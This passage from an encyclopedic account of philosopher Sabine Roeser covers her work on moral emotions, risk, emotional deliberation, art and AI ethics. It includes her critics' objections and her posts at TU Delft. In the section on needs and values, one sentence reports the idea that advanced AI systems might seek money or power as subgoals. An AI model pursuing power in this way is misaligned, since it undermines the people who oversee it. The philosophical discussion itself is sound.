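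She supports it with three claims: moral emotions are necessary for moral knowledge, they contain moral judgments, and moral intuitions are paradigmatically moral emotions, both being states of belief. Roeser thinks each claim is stronger than the last. But the third is weaker than the first in one respect, because "paradigmatically" allows exceptions and "necessary" does not. If even one purely rational intuition counts as moral knowledge, emotion is not necessary for all moral knowledge, even if most intuitions are emotions. This matters in her exchange with her critics.

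### Emotional deliberation and nuclear energy

The 2016 article makes eight recommendations for emotional deliberation, and the book makes ten. Both recommend putting experts and laypeople on an equal footing, talking openly about emotions, and having all participants talk to one another rather than having the public question a panel. Roeser and Pesch suggest round tables for small groups. They think a participant with a biased view may listen more readily to a neighbour than to an expert. They also want moderators to raise values explicitly, ask questions when someone becomes emotional, and treat people with respect.

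Another recommendation is to have a clear procedure, so that people know what will happen to their contributions, and to leave the outcome open. Roeser and Pesch contrast this with a meeting at Barendrecht, where two ministers sat on the stage and told residents at the start that their views did not really matter because the government had already decided. The residents were furious, probably about this treatment as well as the carbon dioxide storage.

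Suppose a government wants to build a nuclear power station near a town. It first has to tell residents what they can still influence. If it has already chosen the site and the design, inviting them to discuss whether they want the station is a fake consultation. If the question is open, residents and engineers meet, and the moderator asks a resident, "What are you afraid of?" She is afraid of an accident like Fukushima. An engineer explains the safety systems and the estimated probability of a meltdown, but she is still afraid, so the moderator asks under what conditions she would be less worried. She says she does not trust the operator and would feel better if an independent body did the inspections.

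Another resident worries about the waste that his great-grandchildren will have to guard. He accepts the engineers' figures, so his worry is about justice between generations. One of the engineers is enthusiastic about the station because it will produce low-carbon electricity, which would benefit the same great-grandchildren. The moderator asks whether they can understand each other's views and what each would do if in charge.

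The group has separated a factual question about accidents from a lack of trust and from a conflict between two duties to later generations. This is progress over arguing about whether the public is irrational. But the recommendations contain no rule for settling the conflict, and Roeser would not want one, because she rejects master principles. Somebody still has to decide, and the residents and engineers may remain as divided as before.

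Her other work on nuclear energy adds requirements for what happens before and after the meeting. Nihlén Fahlquist and Roeser require a legitimate procedure, an ethically justified message and an evaluation of the effects in *Nuclear energy, responsible risk communication and moral emotions* (2015). An official who ran an exemplary meeting but presented only the station's benefits would fail the second requirement. If nuclear energy is a continuing experiment, as Taebi and colleagues argue, the town should also be able to reopen the question when conditions change.

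Roeser and Pesch expect emotional deliberation to be fairer than existing methods, to produce morally better decisions, and to make people more willing to accept the outcome. The claim about fairness is plausible without an experiment, since the procedure lets more people say what matters to them. The claim about acceptance needs testing, and Roeser and Pesch report no trial. Roeser and Steinert (2023), in *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, still call for research on how to use the approach in policy making, for example in citizen panels. In a talk at Delft, Roeser (2024) presented emotional deliberation in much the same form, with nuclear energy among her examples.

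### Reviews and the 2020 symposium

Wouter Kalf's *Boekbespreking* (2018) is a six-page review of the book in the Dutch philosophical journal *Algemeen Nederlands Tijdschrift voor Wijsbegeerte*. Kalf specializes in metaethics. His own book *Moral Error Theory* (2018) is about the view that moral judgments aim at truths that do not exist, which is the opposite of Roeser's realism.

In August 2020 *Science and Engineering Ethics* published a symposium on the book, with an introduction by its organisers, Doorn and Murphy (2020). Madeleine Hayenhjelm, Sven Nyholm and Steffen Steinert wrote commentaries, and Roeser replied to all three. The group was fairly friendly, since Neelke Doorn was a colleague of Roeser's at Delft and Steinert was working with her on the Groningen project, but the objections are serious.

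Hayenhjelm accepts that emotions can guide someone who sees a stranger in difficulty, but doubts that they are as reliable about risk. The harm has not happened yet, and often nobody knows who the victims would be. People can respond only to a description of such a case, and the description already determines what strikes them as morally important.

Roeser replies that people also have emotions about complicated and distant situations, and that they should. She grants that these emotions will vary in reliability, but adds that hard cases make reasoning more fallible too, and that abstract thinking can lose touch with what events mean for the people affected. Her reply answers the general doubt better than it answers the point about descriptions. Officials can describe a nuclear station as protecting our grandchildren from climate change or as leaving them our waste. Both descriptions may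 be accurate, and they will produce different feelings. Emotional deliberation can help if the participants bring competing descriptions, but not if everyone relies on one side's briefing.

Hayenhjelm also asks for a standard for judging whether emotions are correct. Two people who disagree about whether a snake is poisonous can settle the matter by examining the snake, but when one person sees an act as cruel and another sees it as just, each may be feeling what they learned to feel from their earlier beliefs. Roeser wants people to check such reactions using reason and other emotions, but Hayenhjelm does not see how anyone could tell when a check has worked.

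Roeser answers that the moral truths themselves are the standard. She adds, rightly, that intuitionists who rely on reason are fallible in grasping them too. But she explains what makes a moral emotion correct, whereas Hayenhjelm wanted to know how to recognise a correct one. The comparison with colour is weakest here. If a shirt looks black in a dim shop, we can take it outside, because we know daylight is better for judging colours. We have no equally uncontroversial way of finding better conditions for indignation.

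Her remaining objection is that the value of emotions does not show that laypeople should take part in decisions about risk. If a decision is legitimate only when the people affected take part in it, they should be included whatever the value of their emotions. If the aim is moral insight, a single person with the right emotional and rational capacities could supply it, so experts might cultivate their own emotions instead.

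Roeser accepts the democratic argument and agrees that, in theory, one person could grasp the moral truth. In practice, she says, everyone misses something, and people in different positions notice different things. She believes that there are many viewpoints and many morally relevant features but not many conflicting moral truths, so she is not a relativist. Hayenhjelm gives the stronger reason for inviting the townspeople, because it would hold even if the engineers were morally perceptive. But Roeser also gives a reason to listen to them, whereas a government could satisfy a simple democratic requirement by counting votes without finding out why people voted as they did.

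### Important or necessary?

In the same reply, Roeser rejects as too strong Hayenhjelm's reading that emotions are necessary for moral knowledge, and says she argued only that they are important. Yet the first of the book's three claims is that emotions are necessary, and in their article she and Pesch also call risk emotions "necessary" for grasping the ethical aspects of risk.

Roeser does not keep to the weaker wording in the reply either. She writes that concrete ethical judgments require moral understanding and sensitivity to context, and that "emotions are needed" for both. She also says that gaining moral knowledge requires emotion, empirical knowledge and logical reasoning, and that the other two cannot replace emotion. The remark about importance comes from her discussion of laypeople, so she may have been thinking mainly of how much weight their emotions should have in a decision,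 although she applies the remark to the whole book.

A consistent position close to hers is that someone who had never felt any moral emotion would not properly understand what matters in concrete situations, but someone who has felt such emotions need not feel one each time they make a moral judgment. This fits her concession that abstract ethical reasoning does not require emotion.

It also changes the policy implications. An official with an ordinary emotional life could consider the nuclear station calmly and still know that building it would be wrong. Roeser could no longer object that the judgment lacks emotion, but she could say that the official may have overlooked something a worried resident would notice, which is reason enough to ask the resident.

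### Nyholm on moral realism

Nyholm begins with people in Arizona who threw rocks at experimental self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. One man objected to becoming the companies' "real-world mistake". Nyholm thinks Roeser doesn't need her moral realism to explain why such anger deserves attention. She could argue, without assuming that we can perceive moral facts, that our emotions point us to our values, and that ethical reasoning should consult them because it should take account of the full range of our values.

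He argues that it would be unwise to rest advice about technology on a view that most philosophers reject, without claiming that her realism is false. In a survey of users of the website PhilPapers, 56.4 per cent accepted or leaned towards some form of moral realism. But prominent realists such as Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon deny that we perceive moral parts of reality, and think we discover moral truths by finding good arguments.

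Roeser grants that readers can accept her views on moral knowledge and risk without her realism, though she thinks realism makes them stronger. She notes that several of the philosophers Nyholm quotes against her offer ridicule rather than arguments, and that Jonathan Dancy, David Enoch and others hold views close to hers. She also makes her realism sound less strange by explaining that moral perception is only analogous to seeing, and that moral truths "supervene" on empirical ones, meaning that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ empirically. In her view, we need ordinary knowledge of the facts, and then emotion to see their moral importance.

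Roeser and Nyholm disagree mainly over whether ethics needs true answers or only good arguments. In the book, Roeser says that without true answers we "might just as well throw dice or appoint a dictator". Nyholm replies that standards for better and worse arguments are all we need. Roeser's counterexample is a racist who argues coherently from the premise that some people are worth less than others. His logic may be faultless, but his premise is false, and compassion might change his mind even if argument would not.

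The example of the racist is also a problem for Nyholm's short argument. Racist contempt points to somebody's values too, and Nyholm surely does not want ethical reasoning to include them, so he needs some way to say that certain values are mistaken. But Parfit's kind of realism allows for mistaken values just as well as Roeser's does, so the example supports the view that there are moral truths without showing that we perceive them. Roeser's concession to Nyholm is therefore sensible, because her advice on risk depends on the idea that emotions and values can be mistaken but not on her particular account of what they are mistaken about.

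### Steinert on intuition and education

Steinert asks whether all moral intuitions are emotions and, if not, why Roeser privileges the emotional ones. He also suggests treating an emotion as evidence for a basic moral belief, rather than as the belief itself.

Roeser allows that there may be purely rational intuitions. A theory with only one kind of intuition would be simpler, but she thinks "parsimony is overrated" because reality is messy. She gives priority to emotions because she thinks general moral beliefs grow out of concrete experiences, which tend to be emotional. She does not see what Steinert gains by separating intuitions from basic beliefs. One gain would be an easier account of the driver who still feels guilty about an unavoidable accident. The driver could treat his guilt as evidence that he did wrong, while accepting that better evidence outweighs it.

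Steinert also asks how people can improve their emotions. Birdwatchers and wine experts train their perception, although a stick in water still looks bent however much we practise. He warns that empathy can motivate cruelty and that collective anger has often contributed to hatred, so emotions need institutions that encourage their better effects. He suggests evening courses, school lessons and even virtual reality.

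Roeser welcomes the question. The book already recommends using further emotions to reflect on one's emotions, deliberating with others, and engaging with art, though Steinert also questions the chapter on art. In her reply she adds that emotional education should be part of the regular curriculum. Families and schools already provide some of it through habituation, as Aristotle thought, and she wants it included in the teaching of medicine, economics and technology rather than taught as a separate subject. But teachers would have to know which emotional responses to encourage, which raises Hayenhjelm's question about correctness again.

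Roeser and Steinert later suggested that companies let engineers voice their unease, for instance when a cheaper design might be less safe. They also want universities to include emotions in engineering ethics courses and integrity policies. They recognise that this is difficult, because policies are general while emotions respond to particular circumstances, and they leave the problem to further research.

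## Leadership at Delft and research on art and AI, 2015–2026

Roeser also held leadership posts at TU Delft while she was writing about how institutions should deal with emotion. The university's profile of her lists the following posts and dates.

| Post at TU Delft | Period |
|---|---|
| Chair of the Human Research Ethics Committee | November 2014 to the end of 2019 |
| Head of the Ethics and Philosophy of Technology Section | 2015–2020 |
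| Integrity officer | 2018–2021 |
| Head of the Department of Values, Technology and Innovation | January 2021 to October 2024 |
| Member of the Council of Professors | 2021–2024 (chair in 2024) |
| Acting dean of the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management | November 2024 to April 2025 |

Some profiles still list her as head of the section, but she left that post in 2020. She next led the department, which contains that section and two others and has more than 170 academics, support staff and guest researchers. The start date of her deanship is slightly uncertain. Delta's *Nyenrode professor Cokky Hilhorst to become new TPM dean* gives 1 December 2024, the day her predecessor as dean began a new job in Rotterdam, according to TU Delft's *Message from the Executive Board*. Hilhorst succeeded her on 1 May 2025.

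### Teaching, integrity and a knighthood

The university's board asked for a plan to train every Delft student in ethics, at all levels of education, and Roeser led the work on it as section head. Courses in engineering ethics often aim to develop moral sensitivity. In a paper included in TU Delft's *S. Roeser*, a list of her publications, Roeser and her co-authors argue that the version of this idea used in nursing does not transfer easily to engineering. Unlike a nurse, an engineer who designs a pump may never meet anyone who depends on it.

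In 2018, as integrity officer and chair of the Integrity Board, Roeser led the design of a new integrity policy. She also chaired the working group for the university's current code of conduct, which covers how to act, respond to integrity problems, and treat other people and the environment with respect.

On 26 April 2024 Roeser became a Knight of the Order of the Netherlands Lion, a Dutch royal honour, for her scientific and public work in ethics. TU Delft also mentioned in its announcement her work on integrity, careers for young scientists and bringing more women into science.

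By late 2026 she had given up all the posts in the table. She remains professor of ethics at Delft and belongs to the management team of 4TU.Ethics, the joint ethics centre of the Dutch universities of technology.

### Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies

Much of her recent research is part of Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a programme running from January 2020 to December 2029. NWO and the Dutch education ministry fund it through Gravitation, a scheme for large research programmes. The partners include TU Delft, the University of Twente, where Philip Brey leads the work, TU Eindhoven and Utrecht University. Roeser is one of six principal investigators and was vice-chair from 2019 to 2024. She co-leads its research on emotions and its research on art.

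According to TU Delft's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, the ESDiT programme aims to understand how new technologies challenge the concepts and values people use in moral thinking. This goes beyond ordinary risk assessment. Someone assessing a care robot might ask whether it could injure a patient, or whether only rich patients will get one. A philosopher in ESDiT might also ask whether "care" still means the same thing when a robot provides it. One of the programme's three clusters covers digital technologies, including robotics and AI.

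### Art and emotional deliberation

Roeser trained as a painter before she became a philosopher, and art now has a place in her theory. Emotional deliberation requires people to examine their own emotions, which is hard to do alone because upbringing and culture shape both those emotions and the values people use to examine them. Talking to others helps less if everyone grew up in the same culture.

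In 2019 Roeser and Steinert proposed that art can take people beyond the view they started with by appealing to imagination and compassion. They use "techno-art" for visual art and literature that deals with the promises and risks of technology and aims, more or less explicitly, to make its audience think critically. *Frankenstein* and *Brave New World* are classic examples. Such works can make an abstract problem concrete and explore a technology before anyone has built it.

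One of Roeser and Steinert's examples is Patricia Piccinini, whose sculptures of human-animal hybrids one scholar has called "monstrous cute". A visitor may feel disgust and tenderness towards the same creature. Roeser and Steinert think these mixed emotions point to the creature's unclear moral status and raise the question of what we would owe it. A philosopher could raise the same question in a paper, but the sculpture gives the visitor an individual to respond to.

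They also suggest that the disgust could signal the unclear moral status. This is doubtful, and Roeser has been more cautious about disgust elsewhere. People can also feel disgust at an unfamiliar human body, but that does not make the person's moral status unclear. The tenderness may be the better guide here. That would fit her view that one emotion can correct another, but the visitor still has to work out which to trust.

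Roeser and Steinert also argue that artists need independence to be critical, but may need to work with engineers and officials for their art to have any influence. William Verstraeten designed the bright orange exterior of COVRA, the Dutch nuclear waste facility, and made works for the interior about the facility's relation to the nature around it. His work may lead visitors to think harder about nuclear waste, or it may simply make the facility more likeable. Roeser and Steinert propose that artists work in laboratories alongside engineers, as some ethicists already do, and that the ethicists help the artists stay critical.

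In a 2020 commentary, Steinert nevertheless questioned the chapter on art in Roeser's 2018 book. He argued that a work can appeal to compassion without making anyone more compassionate, and he had found no empirical study showing that engaging with art has this effect. He also doubted that it leads to better deliberation, since someone could be moved by Piccinini's creature without changing their opinion of biotechnology.

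Roeser largely agreed, replying that art is fallible and that people can manipulate and distort it like any other source of insight. She added that to cultivate emotions through art, people need several perspectives and a setting where they can reflect on the work and their responses to it.

This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the contribution of art harder to identify. If art helps only when people discuss it with others who see it differently, the benefit may come entirely from the discussion. Researchers could test this by asking some groups to deliberate about nuclear waste after seeing an artwork and others after reading a factual briefing, then comparing the values each group raised. The 2019 article cites a study by Catherine Mobley and colleagues on environmental literature and environmentally responsible behaviour, but behaviour is not the same as compassion, and people who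 choose to read such books may already care about the environment.

Roeser could rely on the weaker claim that an artwork can raise a consideration nobody in its audience had thought of. This would be useful even if the artwork made no one more compassionate.

### Robots and ethical sensitivity

In February 2016 the journalist Addie Schulte interviewed Roeser and Nicole Huijts about robots for the Dutch news site De Correspondent, according to the University of Groningen's *Article in 'de Correspondent'* (2016). The headline translates as "Afraid of robots? Use that fear!"

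A 2022 chapter with Aimee van Wynsberghe and Madelaine Ley suggests what such fear might be about. It reviews research on the ethics of working with robots in industry, including job loss, the reorganisation of work, consent to data collection and whether users have a say in the design. A warehouse worker who says she is afraid of the new robot may mean that it could hit her, but she may also mean that it records how fast she works, and a safety certificate will not reassure her about that. Roeser has also written with colleagues about care robots and the autonomy of elderly people.

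In *Moral Emotions and the Promises and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk in Karlsruhe on 7 October 2021, Roeser applied her general view to AI. She argued that emotions can mislead people about quantities but help them assess justice, dignity and autonomy. She also said that in capacities such as ethical sensitivity and imagination, human emotions "presumably by definition outperform artificial intelligence", because these capacities are embodied and embedded in human life.

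The claim mixes a definition with a prediction. If "ethical sensitivity" means an embodied being's capacity to feel what matters, a machine without a body cannot have it, however well it answers moral questions. This is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it, and a tax office cannot use it to predict whether a machine's decisions will be worse than a person's.

"Outperform", however, suggests a comparison of results, which researchers can measure. They could give the same fifty files on suspected benefit fraud to experienced caseworkers and to an AI system. Judges who did not know the source of each answer would count the morally relevant facts it left out, such as a recent divorce that explains a mistake on a form. The caseworkers might do better, but this would not follow from a definition.

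Roeser could object that this test leaves out much of sensitivity. A caseworker who meets a frightened parent may notice something that isn't in the file. This is a good objection, but it is still a prediction about results, and a better test could include interviews.

Roeser's moral theory also makes it hard to settle the matter by definition. She believes that moral truths hold independently of what anyone feels, so a machine that feels nothing could still produce a correct verdict. She also accepts that some moral intuitions may be purely rational, and a machine's lack of emotion would not by itself rule those out.

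### Needs, values and the Dutch benefits scandal

Danielsen and Roeser (2025) give a fuller argument in an article on emotions, art and the ethical risks of AI. Maria Danielsen is a philosopher at UiT The Arctic University of Norway. She and Roeser adopt the philosopher Soran Reader's idea that important human values come from needs, which Reader defined as requirements "without which our very being is at risk". For example, people value trust because they need relationships. They also adopt Martha Nussbaum's idea that emotions are judgments about what matters to our flourishing. Grief, for example, is a response to the value of the relationship that has ended.

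Needs therefore give rise to values, and values to emotions. An AI system is neither alive nor embodied, so on this account it has no such needs and cannot acquire human values or emotions. Danielsen and Roeser conclude that it cannot genuinely reason according to moral values, although people might delegate some economic reasoning to it. They quote a parallel argument from Nussbaum that immortal beings cannot be courageous, because courage is a way of facing the risk of death.

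Danielsen and Roeser consider the objection that an AI system has needs because it cannot exist without data. They reply that a car needs fuel in the same sense, but only because people need to get somewhere. They also discuss whether advanced systems might seek money or power as a step towards another goal. Such subgoals might play the role that needs play in humans, but they think the resulting values would be neither human nor moral.

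The argument gives a good reason to think that an AI system does not care about people as they care about one another, but it does not show that the system cannot recognise what they need. Nussbaum's immortal could never be brave, but might become quite good at telling brave soldiers from reckless ones after watching enough battles. Danielsen and Roeser need a further argument that nothing can reliably detect a value without sharing the need behind it.

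Their main example is the Dutch tax benefits scandal, which they trace to about 2005. In their account, the tax authorities built an AI system that singled out families with dual citizenship and non-Western backgrounds for extra scrutiny. A tiny mistake could put a family on a blacklist and lead to a demand for enormous repayments. Many families were ruined, marriages broke up and many children were taken from their parents. The government fell over the affair in 2021, and in 2025 many families were still waiting for compensation.

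Danielsen and Roeser object to judging individuals by statistics about their groups, and to treating families as guilty until they prove their innocence. Neither objection depends on a theory of emotion. The two also argue that compassion could have alerted officials to the injustice.

Perhaps it could have, but the officials were human beings with bodies, needs and emotions. People built the racist assumptions into the system and failed to respond to the families for years. The scandal is therefore poor evidence that human sensitivity is better than a machine's. Danielsen and Roeser partly recognise this, since they say that compassion and respect need to correct racist emotions, and that emotions don't guarantee the right values.

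The case better supports their practical conclusion that AI should at most assist with decisions that affect human values. A family in this position needs an official who will listen to its explanation, can cancel the demand and has to answer for a refusal, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the official. The case also supports their view that the usual "human in the loop" should feel care and responsibility, since an official who merely approved the software's output would not have helped these families.

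The article also discusses Toril Johannessen's audio play *The Invention and Conclusion of the Eye* (2017), in which a scientist called Mx writes an encyclopedia entry about the eye with the help of a language model named Triple Star. Mx looks forward to "clear sight", a future in which technology forms images directly in the brain and everyone sees the same thing. Danielsen and Roeser interpret the play as taking the ideal of pure objectivity to an absurd conclusion. They expect listeners to fear losing something central to being human, and to learn from that fear what they value.

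This interpretation is plausible, but Danielsen and Roeser report no responses from listeners. Someone who already shares Mx's enthusiasm might find the future in the play attractive. Steinert's question about whether art changes anyone is therefore still unanswered five years later.

In these writings Roeser takes no position on superintelligence or catastrophic risk from AI, although the 2025 article reports both warnings of existential risk and the reply that these warnings distract from more urgent problems. She and Danielsen worry that AI receives so much attention that people may come to equate the ethics of technology with the ethics of AI and overlook other technologies.

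### AI in healthcare

Roeser's earlier work mostly treats emotion as a way of judging technology. In *Technological mediation of emotional practices*, Bergamin and Roeser (2025) examine how technology influences emotion. Eliana Bergamin works on AI in healthcare at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Bergamin and Roeser start from mediation theory, which holds that technologies shape how people perceive the world and act in it, and which the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek helped to develop. They argue that the theory has neglected moral emotions, and that research on emotions and technology has paid too little attention to everyday practices.

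People who work or live together develop habits of feeling and responding to one another, which Bergamin and Roeser call emotional attunement. A new device disturbs these habits in small ways, which they call emotional glitches. When a ward gets a new glucose monitor, for instance, nurses have to find out whether the beeping frightens patients and learn how to reassure them. The idea comes partly from Martin Heidegger, who observed that a carpenter pays no attention to a hammer until it breaks. Similarly, a glitch can make people notice how a technology is changing the way they care for one another.

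In one of their imagined cases, a nurse has learned to read the moods of a patient with early dementia. An AI system flags the patient as likely to become agitated and recommends sedation. The nurse suspects that a walk would be enough but follows the recommendation. The patient stays calm, and the nurse wonders whether the system prevented a crisis or replaced a moment of care.

In another case, with a happier outcome, a man recovering from surgery tells his nurse that he feels "fine", but a monitoring system has detected poor sleep and signs of stress. The nurse sits down with him, and he admits that he is in pain and did not want to bother the overworked staff. The system picks up a morally important fact that the nurse might have missed, and the nurse responds with care. The case is invented, so it is not evidence about real systems, but it fits a division of labour between people and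 machines better than it fits the Karlsruhe claim that human beings are more sensitive by definition.

Glitches can help people spot moral change, but not reliably. The dementia nurse hesitated only because she remembered caring for the patient without the system. A nurse who started a year after the system arrived might order the sedation without hesitating. The patient would lose the same walk, but nobody would notice any friction. Bergamin and Roeser themselves say that people adapt and then fail to see what has changed.

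This is also a problem for emotional deliberation, which relies on people's emotions to alert them to what is wrong with a technology. If using the technology gradually changes those emotions, people may stop feeling uneasy even though nothing has improved. In that case, their unease is most informative early on, while they can still compare the new routine with the old one.

Bergamin and Roeser leave open whether the changes AI brings to care are good or bad, and how anyone could observe a glitch in practice. They suggest that philosophers study everyday practices directly, as some already do in empirical philosophy. On a hospital ward, philosophers would need to begin this work before the new system arrives.
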